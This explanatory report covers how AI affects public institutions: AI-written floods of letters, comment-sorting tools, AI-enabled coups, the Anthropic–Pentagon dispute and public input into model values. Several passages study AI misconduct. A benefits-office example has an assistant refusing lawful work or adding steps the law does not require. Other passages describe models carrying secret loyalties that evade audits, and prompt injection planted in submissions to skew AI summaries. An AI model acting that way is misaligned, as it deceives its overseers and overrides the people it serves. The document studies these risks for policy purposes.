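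In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 32,000 emails about six issues to roughly 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The reply rate for the GPT-3 emails was lower by less than two percentage points.

Both experiments used models that are now very old, so officials today would find it harder to tell AI-written letters from human ones. The experiments showed that readers cannot do this by style, but neither measured whether a large volume of AI-written letters would delay an agency or change its decision. Detection software cannot reliably identify these letters either, because light editing can defeat it. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use, because it would flag both forgers and residents who used AI to write honest objections.

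### What a developer could change

Developers could cap the number of letters that one account drafts to an agency. However, a trade union helping 20,000 members respond to a proposal looks much the same to the developer as a consultant writing letters from 20,000 invented citizens. The developer cannot tell from the model's use whether the members agreed to their letters. Blocked users can also switch to another model even more easily than people who make election fakes, because a small open-weight model is good enough to write a letter.

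Refusing individual requests would be worse, because it would block legitimate petitions. It would mostly hurt people who write badly, speak another language at home or cannot afford a lawyer, while wealthy objectors would go back to hiring one.

Advocacy platforms such as CiviClick are better placed to prevent forgery because, as deployers, they hold the lists of names and could ask each person to approve the exact text before it goes out. Legislators could require them to keep proof of each approval.

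Developers could also have their agents attach a signed mark to every form they submit, identifying it as submitted by an agent. A public agency could then count these submissions or limit their rate, though anyone running an unmarked agent would escape the limit. Marking would have done almost nothing in the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected, where people pasted in the text themselves, but it could become useful once agents do the filing.

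Developers can probably help most by making their models write shorter, more accurate letters. Britain's information regulator says that AI-written freedom of information requests often misquote the law or need a lot of clarification (Eichler, 2026, *ICO issues guidance on AI-generated FOI requests*). Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that the country's financial ombudsman has received replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision.

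A developer could train its chatbot to ask for missing facts, check any law it cites and keep a letter to a public body to one page unless the case needs more. Users would lose little, since officials are more likely to take in a short letter. In the queue example, halving the reading time cuts the wait to 80 days, while stopping half of the extra comments cuts it only to 200 days. Nobody seems to have tested this in a real office. The developer would not have to judge who deserves to write, and users would have little reason to switch to a model that writes worse letters.

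### Proving that a writer is a person

Agencies could screen out comments from invented citizens by using personhood credentials, which let people prove they are real without giving their names. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks a person once and stores a secret key on their phone. When the person comments, the phone proves mathematically that the issuer approved its key, without revealing which key it is. It also produces a code for that person that stays the same on that agency's site but differs on every other site. The agency accepts one comment per code on each proposal, and nobody can use the codes to track a person from site to site.

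Anonymous credentials protect people who have good reason to comment anonymously, such as employees criticising their own industry. But people can still lend or sell them, and requiring them shuts out anyone who lacks a phone or the right papers unless the agency offers another way to comment.

No agency appears to have tried anonymous credentials of this kind against a real flood of submissions, but more than 100 jurisdictions have some form of ordinary digital identity, which reveals the user's name to the government. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity to the most exposed services so that agencies can limit submissions per person, but they leave measuring how well this works to future research. One of their own cases suggests that such limits may not be enough. South Korea has mandatory digital identity, yet they include its electronic court claims because AI had made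 the filings more complex.

### When AI reads the letters

Governments had introduced AI tools in response to a quarter of the surges in that survey, usually for a single step such as sorting comments. The British government reported in 2025 that its Consult tool had grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, and that experts then checked the results. No other remedy has come much closer to a test at high volume, and this one suggests that agencies can handle large numbers of honest submissions.

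Sorting comments into themes can still miss the ones that matter most. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who answered public comments, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies have to address the substance, and high totals can hide the few comments that would improve a rule. If one engineer out of 20,000 commenters notices that a formula in the proposal is wrong, her comment may fit none of the common themes.

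An agency could test a tool before buying it by hiding 50 comments with known, important points among 20,000 others and counting how many reach an official. It should repeat the test with the same points written in clumsy English, since a tool that favours polished writing would bring back the advantage of educated and wealthy writers.

People will also write submissions to influence the AI models that read them. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies prompt injection, in which someone words a submission so as to redirect the model reading it, as a way to skew the consensus statements that AI drafts from many people's opinions. A model may follow an instruction to ignore all the other letters, even though a human reader would probably dismiss it.

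Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulating such strains before they occur and treating each government channel as a system with limited capacity. An agency could take last year's comments, add more and more AI-written ones, and record when the backlog starts to rise and when the sorting tool starts to miss genuine objections. The results would depend heavily on how the simulated citizens behave, and those written by a single model may be less varied than real ones. This is still a research proposal, and there is no record of an agency getting a timely warning from such a simulation.

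### Votes on statements and panels chosen by lot

An agency can also gather opinions through a platform such as Polis instead of relying on letters. People on Polis vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements. The software then maps the voters, placing those who voted alike close together, and searches for statements that win support in otherwise opposed groups. Submitting ten thousand copies of an argument achieves very little, because each copy adds at most one more statement to vote on.

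Ten thousand false accounts could still distort the votes, so these platforms need an identity check too. They have handled large crowds, including the more than 30,000 people a German political movement attracted to a Polis discussion in 2018. But those people were taking part normally, so the discussion is weak evidence of how well the method would withstand an attack.

Citizens' panels resist flooding much better, because organisers choose the members at random. Sending in a million messages does not improve anyone's chance of selection or enlarge the panel, which usually has 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues. Panels cost a lot per member, though, because organisers have to pay facilitators and compensate members for their time.

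Panels and voting platforms suit broad choices, such as whether to tax gas heaters. They cannot replace appeals, because a person who has lost a disability benefit needs someone to examine their case. They are also a poor way to learn that a particular field floods every winter, which a neighbour might mention in a planning objection.

### Will institutions adapt by themselves?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that institutions will cope. Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain they found as moderate and think collapse is unlikely, because governments have managed earlier surges. Marcum and Paine observe that federal proposals rarely attract 100,000 comments. British bodies are already setting word limits and using templates, and Wiltshire Council is considering AI summaries of long emails. Long-standing law also lets them refuse records requests that cost too much or are vexatious,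 on grounds listed in Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

The quickest ways for institutions to adapt make it harder for everyone to be heard. Australia has considered bringing back fees for records requests. Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from commenting on energy policy, and officials in Japan and Germany dismissed consultation responses in batches. Such measures work, but a fee deters a poor tenant long before it deters a lobbying firm. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that agencies under enough pressure might in effect suspend their duty to respond. Institutions will probably survive AI-written letters, but it is much less certain that they will remain as open as they were.

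Public institutions could become more open, because some of the extra demand comes from people who should already have been heard. Ombudsman Western Australia tells agencies in *AI in complaints* (2026) that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and that clearer complaints help the agencies too. Britain's financial ombudsman makes a similar point about neurodivergent customers. However, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that Germans who use AI to challenge benefit decisions win more often.

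Easier access can also cost governments money they never planned to spend. Britain's welfare department budgets according to how many people have claimed in the past, and many people who qualify for a benefit never apply. If AI helps all of them apply, spending will rise even without fraud. Parliament would then have to find the money or openly reduce the benefit, instead of relying on a difficult form to keep the cost down.

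Loosemore would make many of the forms unnecessary. With people's consent, the government would use what it already knows about them to make an offer: "We think you’re entitled to this. Tell us if we’ve got it wrong." If a benefit arrives automatically, there is no application for AI to write. But the rules have to be simple enough for software to apply, which leaves less room for discretion, and Robodebt showed how much harm a government can do when it trusts its own calculations. Redesigning a service can take years and often requires new legislation. An office can introduce a fee much faster, so governments that want to keep access open have to start the redesign before a surge arrives.

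## Can rules built into a model stop a small group from seizing power with it?

Government offices are slow partly because people do the work, but people can also refuse to do it. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and enough lawmakers got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it partly credited those soldiers and officers for the quick vote.

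Even dictators have needed soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and a plan fails if too many of these people refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this safeguard. A leader whose drones, censors and clerks were all AI systems would need far fewer people. Today's models cannot do all of that work, so the argument is mainly about future models.

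A developer could train its model to refuse illegitimate orders, but a thousand copies of one model are a weaker check than a thousand people. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 officers and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But copies of one model tend to answer the same order in the same way, so nearly all of them may obey. A leader with private access to the model can also reword an order until the model complies, and only then send it to every copy. If the leader tested orders on soldiers this way, some of them would tell others about the plan.

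### Three routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A president or general could openly staff the army and ministries with AI that obeys one person instead of the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve everyone but favours one person, company or state. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

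Model-level interventions offer some protection against each, but the gaps differ.

| Route | Written rules and refusal training | Control of access, and monitoring | Audits of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Useful until the leader retrains the model or buys another | Useful only while the developer hosts the model | Little use, since the loyalty is no secret |
| Hidden loyalty | Little use, since whoever plants it can train around the rules | Can limit who is able to alter the model | The main defence |
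| Exclusive access | Useful only if the insiders use a version that follows the rules | The main defence, but the insiders may control it | Little use |

Rules built into a model work best against a leader who depends on somebody else's model. They are much less effective against people inside the company that developed it, who can change the rules or use a version trained without them.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on power

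Part of Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, closely follows the coup argument. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, and one is helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. But it covers only Anthropic's general-access models, not the others the company has for specialised uses.

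OpenAI's rules are broader and less specific about coups. Its Model Spec prohibits using its models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic processes.

### What tests show about refusals

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 585 harmful political requests, such as a request for a plan to infiltrate and sabotage a rival party. When no one tried to bypass the models' safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with none of the requests for political manipulation, GPT-4o with 2.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 6.2%, and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with 49.4%. Claude and GPT-4o complied more often with requests for help with surveillance, at 6% and 16% respectively.

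These models are now old, but the gap between them shows that a developer's choices matter. In the same study, nearly every harmful request succeeded after the researchers altered the weights of open models, so those choices make little difference once the weights are public.

The requests were also unusually easy to judge, because Pandey and colleagues left out any that could have had an innocent purpose. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests for help in gaining power that named no illegal or harmful method. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost it, 14.5% in which someone else lost power and the user gained none, and 23.6% in which the user took power from someone else. Refusal rates rose in this order for all 24 models.

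Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. In a comparison set of requests that shifted no power but that a cautious model might decline, refusals did not rise with the number of people affected. The models therefore seem to respond to the public stakes and are not just generally cautious.

However, a high refusal rate is not necessarily good. Challengers in an election are also trying to take power from someone, and a model that refused to help them would protect whoever already held office. Martorell and colleagues found that the user's existing power had no clear effect on refusals within any one type of request, but when they combined the types, models refused slightly more often if the user already had more power. The test covered only the models' first answers, with reasoning switched off. In a preliminary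 check on eight models, switching reasoning on made refusals less common.

Models were also roughly twice as likely, in terms of odds, to refuse to help with a power grab when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That could be useful in a ministry where software passes orders to other software, but an agent could get around it by claiming to be human.

A leader who runs an AI workforce also writes its standing instructions. In *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a simple authoritarian instruction made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. The test measured the attitudes models expressed in text, not whether they would obey an unlawful order, but it suggests that a deployer can undo some of a developer's training without changing the weights.

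### Judging a coup one task at a time

The tasks that make up a coup can each look routine to a model. An officer might ask for a duty roster that puts two loyal battalions near the capital on the same weekend. Another might ask for a list of commanders who are due for reassignment, and a lawyer in the president's office might ask for a memo on emergency powers. Armies and governments do all three in ordinary years, so only someone who sees the tasks together and knows what the president intends can tell that they belong to a coup.

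In its constitution, Anthropic suggests that Claude judge legitimacy by asking whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These are sensible questions, but the model usually has only the user's answers to them. Even an open declaration of martial law can be hard to judge at the time. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare it, and the court took four months to rule on whether Yoon had abused that power.

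Developers can look for patterns across an account's requests, as OpenAI does with propaganda, but they may not be able to see requests made on a classified military network. A model with access to more information and more freedom to act on signs of a power grab could mistakenly obstruct a lawful government in an emergency. Refusing a task and explaining why is safer, but people can still give the task to another system.

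### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The clearest test of a developer's power to refuse a government came in 2026 and concerned contracts rather than a coup. Since 2024, Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the main limits in the contract renewed in 2025 were bans on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

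In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

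On the 27th President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* points out a tension between this ban and the same announcement's plan for Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six more months. The formal notice that followed in March was narrower, and Amodei argued that it applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of defence contracts. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

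Rival companies were willing to supply the department. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the weapons clause it published applied only where law or department policy required human control, and the department can rewrite its own policy. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans.

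### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the government had used two different laws against it. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. MeriTalk reports that she ruled for Anthropic on its free speech, due process and administrative law claims. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Reuters, quoted in Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). Under the order, the Pentagon may still stop buying Claude, but it may not use the dispute to cut the company off from unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

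In April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing authorised national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

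The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. In the California case, the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

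### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its two limits, but it told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. The department could still buy AI elsewhere, just as other customers can switch models. One company's refusal therefore delays a determined state for about as long as it takes to install a rival's model.

The refusal also made the demand public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. In a real attempt to seize power, an early public alarm might matter more than the refusal itself. But secrecy rules could prevent such an alarm, and a company that fears the same treatment may say nothing.

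The limits at issue in the case were contract terms, so it doesn't show how well Claude's training would have held. But the Washington ruling matters for training too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, when the court heard arguments in May, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A model that reliably refuses illegitimate orders will sometimes not work as the government wants. If the ruling stands, a developer that improves this safeguard will also strengthen the government's legal case for excluding its model.

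The government's side also has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and a company that can veto a lawful operation also holds power that few people can check.

Congress could resolve much of this. The Cato Institute (2026), which criticised the designation, argues that Congress should set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Congress banned a use, "any lawful use" would no longer include it, and the ban would apply whichever model the department bought. A ban would not stop a leader prepared to break the law, but it would give officials and judges a clear rule to cite.

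### Loyalties hidden inside a model

A developer can also be the source of the danger. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and states as the most likely to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Senior staff at a leading AI company can access the training systems, use models without safeguards and get around monitoring, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over.

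*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone intentionally gives a model without the knowledge of the people who use and audit it. No publicly known model clearly fits that definition. The nearest case is a model in public use, described in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, that looked up one individual's views before answering some sensitive political questions. This matches xAI's Grok 4, which users caught searching for Musk's posts in July 2025. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with its maker. If so, the loyalty was accidental. Users found it only because Grok displayed its searches.

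A deliberate loyalty would be harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small open-weight models a hidden bias towards one politician and tried to detect it by questioning them. The standard tests found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then they succeeded in at most 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked much better and identified suspicious examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total. These were small models with a narrow bias, so the detection rates may not apply to larger ones.

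The results still suggest that an outside auditor has to see the training data and a record of who changed it, because talking to the finished model is not enough. Only the company can provide these, and if its leaders planted the loyalty, they may also decide what the auditor sees.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's rule that Claude should refuse to help even Anthropic seize power is only as strong as the company's checks on the people who could change the rule. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (*Fortune*, October 2026) describes those checks as set out in the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a company that owns a single special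 share.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

This structure protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to drop a costly safety rule. An ordinary company's shareholders might well have objected to losing the Pentagon's business. But the structure also leaves public shareholders with almost no way to remove the founders if they are the problem. The trust is the main internal check, since a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive. However, trustees are unlikely to find a hidden loyalty unless auditors or employees tell them about it.

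### What an employee can report

Secretly training a model to be loyal to a small group would probably take several people today, and any of them could report it. As AI does more of a company's research, fewer people may need to know, so protecting whistleblowers matters most while several people still have to be involved.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, bans retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. But it mainly protects staff whose job is to manage serious safety risks, and it defines a catastrophe by deaths and property damage. If an engineer notices that someone has edited training data to favour the chief executive, the law may cover neither the engineer nor the danger. Legislators could fix this by adding undisclosed loyalties to the dangers the law covers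 and protecting anyone who works on training, including contractors.

### Three bills and the executive branch

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

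Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it comes closest to providing what an audit for hidden loyalties requires, if the evaluators may inspect training data as well as finished models. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

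All three proposals would also give new powers to a department that answers to the president. In 2026 the executive used procurement law against a company that had refused its terms. A future administration with the power to approve or block models could threaten a developer's whole business and ask for a more obedient model in return for approval. Stronger state control might then help create an AI workforce loyal to one leader, which is what Davidson and colleagues fear.

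The same conflict affects audits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* points out that federal agencies have strong reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president.

This is a reason to divide the power to regulate rather than leave it with the companies. Congress could require evaluators to send their findings to its own committees as well as to the Commerce Department, let companies challenge a blocked release quickly in court, and make the military buy from several suppliers so that no single model runs everything. It could also require human officers to command any troops deployed inside the country. That would be somewhat slower and save no money, but a leader would still need the cooperation of people who might refuse.

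## Who should decide which values a government's AI follows?

Few people would object to a rule that stops a model from helping with a coup. But the companies that write such rules also decide how their models handle ordinary public business, where voters disagree about the right answer. Every safeguard a developer adds is therefore also a private company's decision about public matters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this problem arises when alignment works, because the model then does exactly what its developer specified.

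Developers cannot settle who should decide a government AI's values by retraining their models. Two developers have asked the public for advice and changed some rules as a result, but they kept the final say. Governments can do more, as customers and lawmakers, but a president who dictates a model's values may represent the public no better than a company does.

### How a company's rules reach a benefits office

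Suppose a parliament passes a law that lets a benefits office stop someone's payments after three missed appointments. A manager asks the office's AI assistant to draft guidance for staff. The assistant might refuse because it was trained to avoid harming vulnerable people. It might write the guidance but add a paragraph about the hardship such penalties cause. Or it might write guidance that tells staff to send one more warning before stopping payments, a step the law doesn't mention.

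The manager will notice a refusal and can delete an unwanted paragraph, but she may well miss the extra warning. If the office handles 50,000 of these cases a year and the warning changes the outcome in 4% of them, 2,000 people keep payments they would have lost under the law. Nobody in parliament or the ministry chose that policy, though it may be kinder. A different default could just as easily end people's payments too early.

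The office can correct some of this. It can use a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to tell the assistant to follow the law and add no steps of its own. It can fine-tune the model, or train it further, on guidance approved by the office's lawyers. It can also require the supplier, by contract, to switch off a filter or give notice of an update.

OpenAI's specification limits these changes. The company's own rules override everything else, and deployers can customise the model only within them, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. A system prompt could probably remove the extra warning, but not a refusal required by OpenAI's top-level rules. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect defaults to matter most where the buyer lacks the skills or the authority to change them.

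Some defaults may not come from any written rule. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, measured how strongly the internal activity of three small open-weight models pointed towards certain concepts as the models processed everyday dilemmas. One model scored 0.707 for honesty but −0.047 for civic role, which means it represented people as private individuals far more than as teachers, officials or citizens with duties. A newer model scored higher on honesty but no better on civic role. These results suggest that reading a specification won't reveal all of a model's assumptions, although the models are old and the scores do not show that an agency would get worse answers.

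### A check, an unelected authority or a foreign influence?

Defenders of developers' rules see them as a check on the state. If the parliament had told the office to stop payments to one ethnic group, many people would want the assistant to refuse. This argument works well for a short, public list of extreme abuses, like the few things Anthropic says Claude must never do, but it does little to justify a company's influence over how many warning letters an office sends.

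Critics see the same rules as an unelected authority. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) warn that governments may hand important decisions to unaccountable private companies. For high-risk uses, they want affected groups to share formal authority over AI systems, including the right to veto them. They concede that their plan has few ways to make powerful companies comply, and that it is unclear how to choose legitimate representatives for each group.

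Most countries cannot train an advanced model themselves, so the authority over their AI's values is also foreign. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare their position to dependence on SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages. Pressure applied through an AI model can be harder to notice than being cut off from SWIFT, because a ministry may never find out that its software frames a policy question slightly differently.

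*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* provides evidence that models differ in this way. Buyl and colleagues had a range of models describe well-known political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed how favourably the models portrayed them. Moral judgments differed between models from different parts of the world and between American models from different companies. The same model's judgments also changed with the language of the question. The study cannot separate a developer's deliberate choices from the influence of the training text, and differences in how models describe politicians may not carry over to tasks such as drafting benefits guidance. Still, a government that picks a supplier also picks a political outlook, whether or not anyone intended that.

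### What Washington asked of its suppliers

The United States government has used its buying power to influence the values of the AI it uses. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Supporters can fairly argue that taxpayers shouldn't have to fund a company's politics, but the neutrality rule is hard to apply neutrally because it singles out one side's ideas.

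The order's first practical result was to require more documentation from AI suppliers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directs agencies to obtain each supplier's usage policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and a way for staff to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any changes the supplier made to satisfy another government. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years.

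Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the memo read more like the usual rules for high-risk contracts than the order's title suggested. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves.

In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let agencies use a model for any lawful government purpose and barred the model from refusing tasks because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It could have removed a filter or usage policy that blocked an agency's work. But it did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so a refusal learned in training might have survived.

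Industry objected, and by June GSA had withdrawn the broad licence, replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models, and dropped the reference to diversity, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version also omits most of the earlier language on "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers now have to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

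The final clause still gives the executive a lot of power. It took effect on 19 October and overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. Officials who answer to the president therefore decide what counts as ideology, under a clause that Congress never voted on. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how federal agencies' models answered before and after these rules, so the effect on their work is unknown.

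The American government's choices about its own AI could affect other countries too. If developers find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere than to maintain a separate one for that government, a foreign ministry could end up with defaults that American officials helped to shape.

### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

Another way to set a model's values is to ask the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this with 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot on the Polis platform and voted on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant ideas.

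The software found two groups of voters with similar opinions. The researchers then scored each statement s by multiplying the share of each group g that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

A statement's group-aware consensus (GAC) score is calculated by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller agree with a statement. About 83% of all voters agree with it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution at the time. This set the cut-off at about 0.72, so the statement in this example would be excluded.

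*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process promising but objects that it is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, since a large group cannot outvote a small one. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of the people in each group strongly oppose a rule and everyone else supports it, the rule scores 0.90 and passes easily.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

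Neither model leaned more conservative or more liberal than the other. The public's model matched every political group's opinions slightly less well, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. But it was more willing to answer factual questions that sound controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

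Ordinary people can therefore write rules for a model without making it less capable. It is less clear that the model follows those rules. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and they left the model to decide what to do when two rules conflict. *C3AI* (2025) did test whether models follow particular principles, and found that they followed rules about what to avoid better than rules about what to do. More than half of the public's rules were about what to do.

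### Has public advice changed a model in use?

Public input has shaped Anthropic's models, but only a little. In its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported that it had added one principle from its public process, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and that this reduced stereotyping. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, apparently without a comparable public vote.

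OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, launched in 2023, funded ten teams to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI, and each team involved at least 500 people. The programme produced methods rather than binding rules. OpenAI later ran its own pilots with around 1,000 people and credits the pilots with some changes to its February 2025 specification.

A larger exercise followed that August in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's specification, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

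After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes these disagreements suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final wording with the participants. It published the results before the changes took effect, so the results include no test of whether ChatGPT's answers changed.

These exercises changed rules that developers use in training, and Anthropic reported an effect on outputs. None has been shown to affect how a public institution works. The exercises were also advisory, and a company that adopts only the suggestions it likes learns about its users without giving up any authority. Neither company has reported adopting a rule it opposed.

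Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose standing citizens' assemblies on AI. Regulators would have to adopt the assemblies' recommendations or publicly explain why they rejected them. Legislators could require the same of developers that sell to government. Each country would need its own assembly, because a benefits office in Kenya has no particular reason to follow rules that Americans agreed on.

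### Several suppliers, or a model of one's own

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend that public bodies buy from several developers and design systems that let them swap models without a rebuild. The benefits office could then give three models the same request and compare the drafts. Staff will probably notice the extra warning if only one model adds it, but the comparison won't help them if all three do, and rival companies' models often give similar answers.

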